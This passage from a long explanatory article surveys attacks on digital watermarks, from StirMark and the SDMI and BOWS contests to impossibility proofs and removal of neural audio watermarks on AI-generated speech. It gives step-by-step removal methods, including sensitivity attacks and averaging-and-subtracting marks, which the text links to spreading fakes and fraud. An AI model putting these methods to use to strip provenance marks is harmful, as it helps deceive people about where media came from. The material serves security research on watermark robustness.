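The same idea works on images. Petitcolas and colleagues deleted some columns of pixels from a marked image and duplicated others to keep its width the same. The detector for SysCoP, an image watermark, found the mark with an estimated 100% correctness before the attack and found no valid mark afterwards.

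Echo hiding was one of the few methods that survived jitter, presumably because an echo moves with the sound it repeats. The team designed a different attack for it. They estimated the echo's delay from the marked sound, subtracted an echo with that delay, and adjusted the strength of the subtracted echo until their software could no longer detect an echo.

### StirMark and the trouble with fixed lists

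Petitcolas and colleagues noticed that many image watermarks survived rotation, resizing or compression alone but not in combination. They wrote a program called StirMark, after which the audio test suite described earlier was named. In its simplest form, it imitates printing a picture and scanning it again. It stretches, shears, shifts and rotates the image by small random amounts, recalculates the pixels, and adds a small, smoothly varying error to their values. A stronger version also bends the picture slightly, most in the middle, adds finer ripples, and then applies medium JPEG compression.

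One pass of StirMark caused almost no visible loss of quality. Yet on a picture marked with a well-known method from the electronics company NEC, it reduced the similarity between the embedded and recovered marks from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the detection threshold. (Talal Shamoon, who later publicised the SDMI challenge, helped design the method.) The web page *StirMark* reports that the program could more or less reliably defeat every watermarking tool its author had found, especially if the picture was then compressed as a JPEG.

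Mild distortions can add up. Suppose each of four distortions removes a fifth of the remaining score. Any one of them lowers the score from 1 to 0.8, still above a threshold of 0.5, but all four together lower it to 0.41. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten distortions at five settings each need 50 tests if applied one at a time, but nearly ten million if all ten are applied together in every combination of settings.

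StirMark soon became part of a static test, which runs a fixed list of distortions or known attacks against every defence. *Evaluation of copyright marking systems* (Petitcolas and Anderson, 1999) proposed a benchmark of attacks that any system should survive. *Attacks on Digital Watermarks* (2001) reported that the best image watermarks did well against StirMark, but warned that the program did not model the watermarking process properly and so had limited power against sophisticated schemes. Once designers know the list, passing the test may only show that they prepared for it.

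StirMark's inventors had instead taken a particular scheme and looked for a distortion, or a combination of distortions, that would defeat it. This is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs against a specific defence and revises according to how that defence responds. A static test can include attacks already found this way, but it cannot search for new ones that would defeat the next scheme.

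### Robustness and security

Watermark researchers call surviving ordinary processing "robustness" and surviving an attacker "security". Kalker's 2001 paper *Considerations on watermarking security* treats a watermark as a hidden communication channel. In a robust watermark, the channel's capacity declines smoothly as the marked file gets worse. The paper defines security as the "inability by unauthorized users to have access to the raw watermarking channel". Cayre and colleagues explain access as the ability to remove, read or write the hidden message.

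They also point out that intent does not distinguish robustness from security, because someone may compress a picture either to save space or to destroy its mark. In their classification, desynchronisation is one of three ways to defeat robustness, along with weakening the mark and drowning it out. Learning the key and subtracting the mark defeats security. The watermarks that StirMark removed were therefore not robust enough. The mark in the worked example is very robust to noise but completely insecure against anyone who learns its signs. A watermark that has to resist removal needs both robustness and security.

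*Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) compared three image watermarks and found that they had similar robustness but very different security. Broken Arrows dates from 2008, while Videoseal and TrustMark are recent and built on neural networks. Gesny and Giboulot marked 200 images at equal strength and set each detector to one false alarm in a million. Against attacks that used no feedback, all three watermarks survived until the attack lowered the image's PSNR to 30 dB or less.

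They then gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector, including the Broken Arrows key. Removing the neural marks took changes close to 60 dB, smaller than the rounding of pixel values. Removing the Broken Arrows mark from every image took changes of around 40 dB, about ten times larger in amplitude. The comparison did not include geometric changes, so it does not show which scheme would do best against a tool like StirMark.

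### Can any watermark survive every attack?

Petitcolas and colleagues left open whether any marking scheme could resist a distortion chosen specifically to defeat it. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, no watermark for generative AI can be strong. A strong watermark is one that no attacker with limited computing power can remove without seriously damaging the output's quality. The proof still allows weak watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes.

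The proof depends on the attacker being free to change the original a great deal, as long as quality holds up. A pirate wants the same song, but a student who submits a watermarked essay would be just as happy with a different essay that would get the same grade.

The theorem assumes that the attacker has two tools. A quality oracle scores how well any output answers the prompt (unlike SDMI's oracles, it reveals nothing about the watermark). A perturbation oracle makes small random changes, for instance by replacing a few words, and has some minimum chance of preserving quality. The attack is a random walk:

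1. Start from the watermarked output.
2. Make a small random change.
3. Keep the change if quality is at least as high as at the start, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat many times.

The remaining assumption is that this walk mixes. It must be able to reach any sufficiently good output from any other by passing only through good outputs, and it must not fall into a fixed cycle. Then, after enough steps, the probability of ending at a given output hardly depends on where the walk began. It depends on the two oracles, neither of which uses the watermark key.

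A detector should rarely raise a false alarm on an output chosen independently of its key. If ε_pos is the false-alarm rate and ε_dist measures how far the walk still is from complete mixing, the final output escapes detection with probability of at least

(1 − ε_pos)(1 − ε_dist)

So the low false-alarm rate that makes a watermark usable also ensures that the attack works in the simplest case, where every change preserves quality and the walk mixes from any starting point. The main theorem requires mixing only among outputs of roughly median quality or better, and guarantees about half this success rate. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or which scheme was used.

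Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks, using 200-token news passages (a token is a word or part of one) generated by the language model Llama 2. A much weaker model proposed replacement words. The average detection score for one scheme fell from 6.2 standard deviations above that of unmarked text to 1.6, and the other two fell from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4 judged the results and preferred the originals only slightly. The attack also worked on two image watermarks, but the researchers regarded those results as preliminary because the model making the changes was not much weaker than the one under attack.

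The assumptions are open to dispute. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested them on text. To measure mixing, the researchers started from two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which answer it came from. The models were right in all 4,555 tests. The best automatic judge of quality scored only about 77% against human judgements (on F1, a measure of accuracy). The researchers also doubted that small edits can connect all good texts, because turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time would probably produce some very bad stories along the way.

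In the experiments, the random walk removed the watermark in 26% of cases on average, and in about 10% after allowing for texts that human reviewers found worse than the original. This is good evidence that the attack is harder in practice than the theorem suggests, but weaker evidence that the watermarks are safe. Complete mixing guarantees removal but isn't necessary for it, because a text can lose its watermark long before it loses every trace of its origin.

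The averages also cover 21 pairings of a watermark with an editing method, including word-by-word methods that rarely worked. A real attacker would choose the method that works best against the target. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one of the three watermarks in 75% of cases, or about 49% after human review. The best results against the other two were about 23% and 18%. Reviewers saw at most 20 texts per pairing, so these figures are rough. The judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, and Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better ones could make the attack practical.

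Gesny and Giboulot found the original random-walk attack on image watermarks slow and inefficient. They replaced its quality judge with PSNR and its image edits with patches from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures. The attack then worked far better with a fraction of the computation, so the failure of one version of an attack is little evidence that the next will fail.

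Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, found a limit on watermarks that hide a string of bits, and the limit requires no oracles. Flipping each bit with probability one half produces a random string, so a detector that still reported a mark would also report one in random, unmarked content. Such a watermark therefore cannot survive changes to more than half its bits while keeping false alarms rare. They also proved that marks can survive any smaller share of changes if each bit changes independently, but an attacker may coordinate the changes.

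An ordinary edit can reach this limit. Francati and colleagues cropped and resized pictures carrying a recent watermark that hides its code in Stable Diffusion's starting numbers. About half the signs flipped, and the detector consistently failed to recover the code, although the pictures looked intact.

An attacker may need to do more than remove the mark. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) accepts the conditions of the impossibility theorem as natural but argues that they miss the attacker's real aim. Someone who spreads a fake political photograph wants to be able to deny that it is fake. In the paper's experiments, current removal tools left forensic traces in the images, so an investigator might still notice that they had been altered. Future tools could try to hide those traces too.

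## What can an attacker learn from a detector that only says yes or no?

SDMI's entrants had matched clips to compare and used the oracle mainly to check their work, but entrants in a later contest, Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS), had little except the oracle. In December 2005 ECRYPT, a European research network on cryptology, posted three watermarked greyscale photographs online, without the unmarked versions. They showed a strawberry, a woodland path and a church, each at 512 × 512 pixels. Entrants had to make the mark undetectable in all three pictures while keeping the PSNR above 30 dB, and the highest average PSNR won. *Design and Analysis of the First BOWS Contest*, by the organisers Piva and Barni (2007), gives the aim as finding out how and when a massive worldwide attack could break such a system with the least damage to the pictures.

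The BOWS contest's online detector took about two seconds to report whether it had found the mark and, separately, the picture's PSNR. *Lessons from the BOWS Contest* (Westfeld, 2006) points out that it reported on the mark even when the PSNR was far below 30 dB. SDMI's oracle had combined the tests for the mark and for quality into a single answer.

The organisers kept the algorithm secret in phase one, which ended on 15 March 2006. They then revealed that they had used a published method by Matt Miller, Gwenaël Doërr and Ingemar Cox, and kept the detector online for three more months without offering a prize.

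### What ordinary edits did to the mark

Westfeld, a computer scientist in Dresden, began with simple edits. To remove the mark with random noise, he had to add so much that the PSNR fell below 20 dB. Darkening hardly worked. The detector still found the mark at about 1% of the original brightness, when each picture had only four nearly black shades left.

Rotation was far more effective. Turning the strawberry picture by 0.53 degrees removed its mark, and the other two pictures needed less than 0.3 degrees. Few viewers would notice such a small turn, but it lowered the PSNR to between 22.9 and 28.9 dB, too low for the pictures to qualify. *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System* (Comesaña and Pérez-González, 2007) says that a measure based on squared error was supposed to keep geometric attacks out. Someone who only wanted a clean-looking copy could have stopped here, but the contest tested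 only how little squared error it takes to remove the mark.

### Wrecking a picture to find the mark

Scott Craver, who had been on the team that attacked SDMI's watermarks, entered with Idris Atakli and Jun Yu. They wanted to work out the hidden design before trying to remove the mark. They submitted pictures so badly damaged that a mark could survive only if it was hidden in one particular way. If the detector still found the mark, their guess about the design was probably right.

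Watermarks are often hidden in the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. It divides a picture into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and describes each as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from flat grey to fine checks. A number called a coefficient gives the strength of each pattern. The detector still found the mark in one of the team's test pictures even though its PSNR was only 3.956 dB. This suggested a transform on 8 × 8 blocks, and further tests supported the DCT.

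The team then erased groups of patterns from every block. Many watermarks use coarse and medium patterns, so the team expected the designers to have chosen those, in a simple geometric arrangement. By erasing as much as they could without losing the mark, they narrowed its location to 12 patterns per block, or 49,152 coefficients in the whole picture.

Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007), in *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, call a mark super-robust if it survives some kind of damage far beyond what anyone would reasonably expect. They consider this a security weakness, because the damage a mark survives helps an attacker identify the design. A designer could easily have listed survival at 1% brightness as a strength. SDMI's oracle would not have leaked this information, because it rejected every badly damaged file whether or not the mark was still there.

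Once they knew where the mark was, the team removed it as follows:

1. Sort the 49,152 coefficients by size.
2. Starting with the largest, distort them until the detector no longer finds the mark.
3. Go back through the distorted coefficients, restoring one at a time. If the mark reappears, distort that coefficient again.

This leaves only a few distorted coefficients. The team first set them to zero, but found that multiplying them did less damage. In one picture, multiplying seven coefficients by 3.4 removed the mark at a PSNR of 37.53 dB, and multiplying only four by 3.55 raised that to 39.67 dB. The team won phase one with an average of 39.22 dB. PSNR averages error over the whole picture, so the scores stayed high even though the few altered blocks were obvious.

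### Measuring a detector with noise

Craver and his co-authors later automated part of this work for a common type of detector. This detector treats the picture and the secret pattern as arrows in a many-dimensional space, and reports a mark if the angle between them is small enough. The pictures it reports as marked therefore fill a cone around the secret pattern. If θ is the largest angle the detector accepts, its threshold is cos θ.

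The attacker starts with a marked picture and adds a little random noise. The attacker keeps the noise if the detector still finds the mark, discards it otherwise, and then repeats the step with new noise. After many steps, the picture is mostly noise but lies along the surface of the cone. The researchers call this a noise snake.

Two snakes grown separately lean away from the centre of the cone in different random directions, which in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The angle φ between the snakes then satisfies

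cos φ = cos² θ

The attacker can measure φ directly and calculate the threshold from it. On a test detector with a threshold of 0.5, Craver and colleagues needed an average of 1,016 queries to grow the two snakes. Further queries let them estimate how many coefficients the detector used. From the threshold and the number of coefficients, an outsider can make a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. For this detector it was about 2 in 10³³, which is too low to measure by testing unmarked pictures.

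In the contest itself, the team needed only dozens of queries, because they already knew how people usually build watermarks.

### The sensitivity attack

In 1997, Jean-Paul Linnartz and Ingemar Cox, who later helped design the BOWS watermark, described a more general attack. It uses files so close to the detector's boundary that a small change can switch the answer between yes and no.

Take the earlier mark of +1s and −1s on 10,000 coefficients, with an untouched score of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. The attacker doesn't know any of the signs and proceeds in three steps:

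1. **Find the boundary.** Damage the file until the mark disappears, then try the point halfway between the marked and damaged versions. Keep halving the gap. If the damaged file scores 0, nine halvings give a file that still tests as marked but scores within 0.002 of the threshold.
2. **Estimate the direction.** Add 20 to one coefficient. This changes the score by 20/10,000 = 0.002, upwards if the mark's sign there is +1 and downwards if it is −1. If the mark disappears, the sign is −1. Undo the change and repeat with the next coefficient.
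3. **Take the shortest way across.** Return to the original marked file and subtract slightly more than half the mark.

The attack takes about 10,000 queries and leaves a PSNR of about 54 dB. Each query reveals one sign regardless of the others, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the whole sequence from 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Doubling the length of the sequence only doubles the time the attack takes.

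The attacker can also stop early. With *m* of the *n* signs known, subtracting 0.5*n*/*m* at each known position removes the mark, and the mean squared error is

MSE = 0.25 · n/m

So 1,000 signs are enough for about 44 dB, and ten times as many queries improve the result by 10 dB.

The BOWS watermark was less predictable than the simple example. Its detector decoded a hidden message and compared it with the correct one, using a method that probably made the boundary irregular. When Westfeld first tried the attack, he raised and lowered each of 4,096 coefficients by 20. In the simple example, exactly one of the two changes would have removed the mark for every coefficient, but here neither change removed it for 2,802 coefficients, and either one did for 308.

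He therefore started from a crude attack that already worked. Changing three coefficients in the strawberry by about 600 each removed the mark at 42.6 dB, but the damage was clearly visible. He then added a fourth coefficient and calculated on his own computer how much smaller the changes could be while still improving the PSNR, before querying the detector. If the mark was gone, he kept the new coefficient on his list. After about 2,500 queries he had found 30 useful coefficients, and combining them gave 49 dB.

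After about 100,000 queries per picture, Westfeld reached 60.74 dB for the strawberry, 57.05 for the path and 57.29 for the church. About 95% of the pixels were unchanged, and the rest changed by at most 4 of the 255 grey levels. He described the changes as unobtrusive, if noticeable at all.

Comesaña and Pérez-González used a version that assumes nothing about the watermark. It adds random noise to the picture and measures how much noise it takes to reach the boundary. It then alters the noise slightly at one pixel and measures again, repeating this for every pixel to find which changes shorten the distance to the boundary. One full round gave 56.3 to 58.2 dB. Measuring only 4,096 of the 262,144 pixels was enough to put all three pictures above 40 dB.

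Such results can be fragile. A reviewer copied the attacked pictures out of a PDF of the paper, and the detector found the mark again. Comesaña and Pérez-González reproduced this with two of the three pictures. They suspected that copying had smoothed away more of the attack than of the watermark, and a smoothing filter did make all three marks detectable again. An attacker can leave a safety margin. In the worked example, subtracting the whole mark instead of half reduces the score to zero, and the PSNR is still 48 dB.

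### How much did publication help?

Westfeld's winning average in phase two was 58.07 dB, which is 18.85 dB above the winning average in phase one and means about 77 times less squared error. The algorithm had been published by then, but entrants also had three more months and the experience of phase one, so the two results alone are not enough to tell how much publication contributed.

The individual attacks are more informative:

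| Attack | Knowledge of the design | Queries | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craver and colleagues, phase one | worked out through the oracle | dozens to find the design | 39.22 dB average |
| John Earl, phase one | not published | about 1,500 | about 35–38 dB |
| Westfeld, partway through phase two | published | about 2,500 | 49.0 dB on one picture |
| Westfeld, final result | published | about 100,000 per picture | 57.1–60.7 dB |
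| Comesaña and Pérez-González, blind attack | not used | unlimited, on their own computers | 56.3–58.2 dB |

Westfeld had located the 12 patterns per block before the organisers revealed the algorithm. His best phase-one entries, submitted just before the deadline, smoothed out blocky traces left by the watermark and reached 31.6 to 35.9 dB. He began the sensitivity attack on 24 March, nine days after phase one ended. He thought that knowing the algorithm had spared him some dead ends, but that he could have reached the same quality without it.

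Another team, Gaëtan Le Guelvouit, Teddy Furon and François Cayre, said they had learned the secret algorithm from people during phase one, through social engineering. According to Comesaña and Pérez-González, the team's best results were between 34 and 37.4 dB, below the average of the winners, who had no such tip. A large query attack that didn't use the algorithm was therefore much more effective than knowing the algorithm without running such an attack.

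Publishing the method also helped attackers find the secret key. Comesaña and Pérez-González did not formally enter, because one of them was on the steering committee, but they used only public information. They found code for the method online and tried one key after another. After nine days on a shared computer, key 7,168 decoded all three pictures to the same message, "BOWS*". With that key, they could run the detector on their own computers as often as they liked, which made their blind attack practical. They could also remove the mark directly, at 53.5 to 56.9 dB, by moving each picture towards a version carrying a slightly different message.

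The fault was in the key, which a search could find in fewer than 2¹³ attempts. Petitcolas and colleagues had asked for 2⁶⁴ possible keys. After publication, the weak key gave attackers unlimited queries, which they used for most of the rest of the attack.

The query limits matter just as much for interpreting the contest. The organisers first allowed 40 queries a day from each internet address, then raised the limit to 5,000 in January and lowered it to 3,000 at the end of March. For the first six weeks, nobody qualified on all three pictures. If the contest had ended then, the organisers could have reported that the watermark had survived a worldwide attack. By March attackers had defeated it with visible damage to the pictures, and by June with almost none, though the watermark had not changed. A claim that a watermark resists attack at 30 dB therefore means little unless it includes how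 many queries the attackers had, how quickly they got answers, and what those answers contained.

### Broken Arrows and the second contest

ECRYPT ran a second contest, BOWS-2, from 17 July 2007 to 17 April 2008 (IEEE Signal Processing Society, *Break Our Watermarking System 2nd Ed*). Furon, whose team had discovered the first contest's secret, designed the new watermark with Patrick Bas. *Broken Arrows* (Furon and Bas, 2008) describes a mark with no hidden message, so the detector only decides whether it is present. The detection region is based on a cone, like the one that noise snakes measure.

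The designers changed several features that attackers had exploited. They moved the mark from a few DCT patterns to wavelet coefficients, which describe a picture's detail at different places and scales. They made the mark stronger where the coefficients were larger, since people notice changes less in busy areas. They made the watermark more varied and gave the detection region an irregular, partly random border, so that an attacker who found one part of the border would learn less about the rest.

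Furon and Bas tested the mark on 2,000 pictures at an average quality of 43 dB, with a false-alarm rate below 3 in a million. One comparison in *Broken Arrows* covers fourteen kinds of ordinary processing: two levels of denoising, four of compression and eight changes of scale. Furon and Bas concluded that the mark's overall robustness was a promising basis for the challenge.

In the first of the contest's three episodes, entrants could make 30 queries a day from each internet address, and the watermark, Broken Arrows, proved very robust. The organisers lifted the limit in the second episode to allow sensitivity attacks. *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* (Westfeld, 2009) reports a way around the watermark's built-in countermeasures, and that such attacks can reveal up to one bit about the watermark per query. In the later episodes, attackers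 could also study many pictures marked with the same key, which exposed further security flaws. The designers responded with a variant that averages wavelet coefficients and with advice on making the mark leave fewer traces.

The redesign still probably made the shortest way out of the detection region much longer. Gesny and Giboulot's attack needed changes of around 40 dB even with the Broken Arrows key, whereas Westfeld had removed the first contest's mark without its key at 58 dB, which is a much smaller change. The comparison is rough because the pictures and the strength of the marks differed.

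### Limiting and confusing the attacker

A low query limit can make a large sensitivity attack impractical. Westfeld used about 300,000 queries on the three BOWS pictures, which would have taken about twenty years at the original limit of 40 a day. But under the same limit, Craver's team could have collected their dozens of answers within days, and Earl's 1,500 queries would have taken 38 days.

The limit also applied per internet address, not per attacker. Comesaña and Pérez-González note that their attack can be split among several people if each has access to a detector. A limit on a website also doesn't stop someone who has their own copy of the detector.

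The operator can also give away less in each answer, for example by refusing to test badly damaged pictures, which would have stopped the submission at 3.956 dB. Craver and colleagues doubt that designers can guarantee protection against this kind of probing, because a mark hidden in some features of a picture will survive the destruction of all the others. The operator of a public detector may also lack an original to compare with the submission, and so can't measure the damage directly. A sensitivity attack doesn't need badly damaged pictures once the attacker has found one acceptable file without a mark.

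Jean-Paul Linnartz and Marten van Dijk proposed randomising the detector's boundary in 1998 to make answers near it unreliable. In the worked example, suppose that only 60% of these answers give the right sign. An attacker who asks once about each coefficient can still subtract 2.5 times the guessed sequence, which lowers the score by (2 × 0.6 − 1) × 2.5 = 0.5 on average. This brings the score to the threshold, and a slightly larger change removes the mark at about 40 dB instead of 54.

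If the detector makes a fresh random choice each time, the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. About 65 repetitions would raise the accuracy from 60% to 95%. If the same file always gets the same answer, the attacker can vary other parts of the file slightly between queries. Randomisation therefore makes the attack take more queries but doesn't prevent it. It also makes the detector less reliable for files near the boundary that nobody has tampered with.

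## Have watermarks for AI-generated media done better?

The designers of the BOWS watermarks chose where to hide the mark and how to detect it, while designers of watermarks for AI-generated media mostly leave both decisions to neural networks trained on examples. In audio, these learned marks generally survive ordinary processing better than hand-designed ones. But attackers have removed most of the marks in published tests, usually without access to the detector and sometimes with free software for cleaning up noisy recordings.

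### How a network learns to hide a mark

A neural watermark consists of two networks. The embedder takes a recording or picture and a message, which is a short string of bits, and returns a marked version. The detector takes a file and returns the message, a score for whether a mark is present, or both. Designers train the two together:

1. The embedder hides a random message in a file.
2. A program distorts the marked file, for instance by compressing it, adding noise or cutting off the high frequencies.
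3. The detector tries to read the message from the distorted file.
4. The training program adjusts both networks slightly, so that the message becomes easier to recover and the marked file stays closer to the original.

Let E be the embedder, D the detector, x a file, m a message and T a distortion. In simplified form, training reduces the average of

error(D(T(E(x, m))), m) + λ · d(x, E(x, m))

The first term measures how badly the detector misreads the message. The second measures how much the mark has changed the file, and λ sets the balance between them.

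The designers choose in advance which distortions T can be. The first term therefore stands in for the average failure rate F_avg, with their list as the distribution of benign transformations. The formula has no term for the worst-case rate F_worst. In effect, they have built a static test into the training. Some designers also train against known attacks, which helps with those attacks, but the result is still an average over changes that somebody thought of beforehand.

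The second term pushes the mark into details that people don't notice. Compression software saves space by discarding such details. If MP3 is on the list, the networks learn to use details that MP3 keeps, but a later format may discard those too.

Gesny and Giboulot point out that modern detectors also have no secret key. This fits poorly with Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Anyone who obtains a copy of the detector can calculate which small changes lower its score the most, then erase marks or copy them onto other files.

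### What happens to marked speech

In *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 audio watermarks and tested nine of them on speech and music. The watermarks' designers had mainly claimed robustness to direct changes to the signal, such as noise and compression, and none had shown that a mark survived being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Wen and colleagues added re-recording and AI models that convert or imitate a voice, for a total of 22 kinds of attack in 109 settings. The attacker knew nothing about the watermark and could not query its detector.

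None of the nine watermarks survived all 109 tests. That alone would be weak evidence against them, since few watermarks could pass so many tests of varying severity. Wen and colleagues also found eight new attacks that were highly effective against all nine, which is stronger evidence.

O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow*, give a clearer picture of which changes matter. They marked 200 five-second clips of clean speech with each of five neural watermarks and applied 28 changes. They allowed each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of unmarked clips, at least ten times the rate that a large platform might tolerate. The table shows how many marked clips the detectors still caught after six of the changes:

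| Change | Timbre | WavMark | AudioSeal | MaskMark | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Faint noise (20 dB below the speech) | 100% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Change of speed by up to 5% | 27% | 0% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| FACodec, a neural speech codec | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 44% |
| VoiceCraft's neural speech codec | 6% | 0% | 1% | 7% | 2% |
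| Faint noise, then a neural denoiser | 4% | 0% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

Four of the five watermarks look excellent in the first row, but the third row shows an old weakness. Steinebach and colleagues found around the time of the SDMI challenge that small changes in length or pitch removed commercial watermarks.

A codec is a program that compresses and decompresses sound. FACodec encodes speech at 4,800 bits a second, about 1/300 of a CD's data rate. At such rates a codec must discard fine detail, and its decoder fills in plausible new detail that doesn't contain the mark. O'Reilly and colleagues write that such codecs reduced detection to near zero for every watermark. Their figures support this for VoiceCraft's codec, but the Collaborative detector still caught 37% to 44% of clips that had passed through three of the other codecs.

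The denoiser worked against all five watermarks. Noise alone at this level left three of them fully detectable, but it covered fine detail in the speech, which the denoiser replaced with detail it generated. By an automatic estimate, the result sounded about as good as the original. The attacker doesn't need to know which watermark the file carries, or even whether it carries one.

Phone services and video sites may also start to use neural codecs routinely, and would then erase watermarks without meaning to. This is another problem with training on a list of benign transformations, because the list can go out of date while marked files are still in circulation.

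### Choosing the attack to fit the mark

SDMI's entrants compared a song with its marked version and worked out each attack by hand. Kumara (2026), in *How Fragile Is Your Watermark?*, turned this into a routine. The attacker sends recordings to a watermarking service, gets marked versions back, and takes four measurements of the difference:

- If most of the mark's energy lies in one narrow band of frequencies, the attacker filters out that band.
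- If several bands each carry the whole message, the attacker cuts off the entire range that the mark occupies.
- If the mark looks much the same in every recording, the attacker subtracts an average of it.
- If each bit of the message adds its own fixed pattern, the attacker estimates those patterns and subtracts them.

An attacker needs fewer than 300 requests to the embedder to measure a watermark and prepare an attack on it. The attacker can then apply the attack to any number of new files without further requests, and never has to query the detector. The requests are free for watermarks whose embedder anyone can download.

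Kumara tried this on ten watermarks, using 100 four-second clips of speech, singing and music for most of them. In the results below, getting 50% of the message bits right is no better than guessing. PESQ automatically scores speech quality from about 1 to 4.5, and Kumara treats anything above 3.5 as nearly transparent.

| Watermark | Attack | Message bits correct | Clips in which the detector still reported a mark | PESQ |
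|---|---|---|---|---|
| audiowmark | subtract average | 48% | 0% | 4.22 |
| WavMark | subtract average | 6% | 6% | 4.17 |
| SilentCipher | subtract average, scaled to loudness | 10% | 20% | 3.84 |
| AudioSeal | filter out one band | 61% | 5% | 3.62 |
| Timbre | subtract bit patterns | 63% | 100% | 3.99 |
| DNN-AWM | cut off the high frequencies | 59% | 100% | 3.34 |
| AWARE | subtract average | 81% | 9% | 2.39 |
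| AlignMark | subtract average | 61% | 100% | 1.69 |
| VoiceMark | subtract average | 62% | 54% | 1.52 |
| WMCodec | subtract average | 57% | 100% | 1.47 |

(WavMark and SilentCipher score far below guessing, probably because their detectors returned no message for most clips.)

Kumara counts the first six watermarks as removed and the last four as resistant, but the right count depends on the purpose of the mark. With Timbre and DNN-AWM, the attack damaged the message, which might identify the user who made the clip, but the detector still recognised every clip as marked. Someone who only wanted to know whether the speech was synthetic could still have found out. By that standard, the attack removed four watermarks with little loss of quality. It also prevented detection of AWARE in 91% of clips, but with lower audio quality (a PESQ of 2.39).

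AudioSeal's watermark, like that of SDMI's technology C, was concentrated in a narrow frequency range. About 88% of its energy lay in a single band near 1.25 kHz, and filtering out that band made the detector miss 95% of clips. A filter near 1,350 Hz had similarly removed C's mark, though the closeness of the two frequencies may be a coincidence. Subtracting an average mark worked even better against AudioSeal. It reduced detection to 1%, made decoding the message no better than guessing, and left the speech sounding better than the filter did.

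O'Reilly and colleagues had also tested AudioSeal with two filters, one that removed everything above 4 kHz and one that removed everything below 500 Hz. The detector caught every clip both times, but neither filter removes the band around 1.25 kHz. A tester using a standard list of attacks could therefore report that AudioSeal withstands filtering, even though an attacker who examined the watermark first could remove it with a filter.

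The study's limits could make the watermarks look weaker or stronger than they are. Kumara judged quality with automatic measures instead of listeners. It left out small time shifts because those measures line up the two recordings before comparing them, so they can't show whether a listener would notice the shift. It also left out trained attacks, in which a network learns from many examples to remove marks. The last four watermarks resisted simple arithmetic and filters but were not tested against stronger methods.

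### The marks that held out

AlignMark's designers made it stronger than most watermarks by tying it closely to the features of the speech itself, but it was soon defeated. In *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked it and five other watermarks with programs that clean up speech. The attacker had a single marked file and no information about the watermark.

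The AlignMark detector still caught 98.5% of clips after noise was added only 10 dB below the speech, which made the recordings sound terrible. Ordinary denoisers didn't help the attacker much. Programs that redraw the speech's spectrum also failed, apparently because they reproduced the watermark along with the voice. UniSE, a program built around a language model, converts speech into a sequence of tokens and synthesises the words again. It reduced detection to 6.5%, or to 9.5% without any added noise. The output scored well for naturalness, but Zhong and colleagues note that the speaker's voice changes somewhat. That may not matter to someone spreading a fake news report, but it matters more to a fraudster imitating a particular person.

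Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaMark*, offer the best evidence on the other side. Their watermark also starts from a tokeniser-like idea of what the speech contains. A pre-trained network describes each moment of the recording by a list of 768 numbers, *z*, that captures features such as the words and the tone of voice. The embedder adds the same small shift to every list:

δ = α · ‖z‖ · f

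Here *f* is a direction that depends only on the message, ‖z‖ is the average size of the lists, and α is a small number that sets the strength of the mark. Another network turns the shifted lists back into sound. To find the mark, the detector converts the sound into lists again and averages them over time. This resembles the simple additive scheme y = x + αw, but it changes a description of the speech instead of the sound samples.

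Li and colleagues tested LambdaMark against HarmonicAttack, a network that learns to remove watermarks from pairs of clean and marked recordings. HarmonicAttack had defeated all four watermarks in its designers' tests. LambdaMark's detector still caught 97% of marked clips and raised no false alarms, while AudioSeal's caught none. Surprisingly, LambdaMark did worse against compression, catching 75% of marked clips after conventional formats such as MP3 and 70% after the neural codec EnCodec, although it did better on a second set of recordings. The paper's headline figures of 87.5% and 85% are higher because they also count unmarked clips that the detector correctly identified as unmarked.

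The four people who designed LambdaMark also designed HarmonicAttack, but they built that attack to exploit marks hidden beneath the louder parts of a sound, and LambdaMark hides its mark elsewhere. An attack designed for LambdaMark might start by estimating the shift *f*. Recordings that carry the same message all move in the same direction, so an attacker with the same pre-trained network could try averaging many of them. The tests did not include an attack of this kind.

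Two attack studies from September 2026, one by Zhong and colleagues and the other, *SweepMark*, by Ding, Ma and colleagues, did not include LambdaMark either. *SweepMark* shows how much it can help to design an attack for watermarks. Three existing speech-enhancement programs, run without added noise, defeated four watermarks in only 3% to 37% of cases on average. The SweepMark team trained a similar program on clean speech with faint, steady tones added to stand in for watermarks they had never seen. They then amplified whatever the program removed and subtracted it from the recording. Average success rose to 92% on one set of recordings and 96% on another, without any queries or matched pairs.

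The case for LambdaMark still rests largely on its designers' tests. They planned to release the code on publication, which would make the watermark easier for others to attack. Compression may remain a problem for any watermark that works on a neural description of speech, because a codec that keeps only the essentials of speech leaves little room for anything else. *NeuMark* (2026) describes another watermark of this kind and names extreme neural compression as its most difficult attack.

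### Erasing the Invisible

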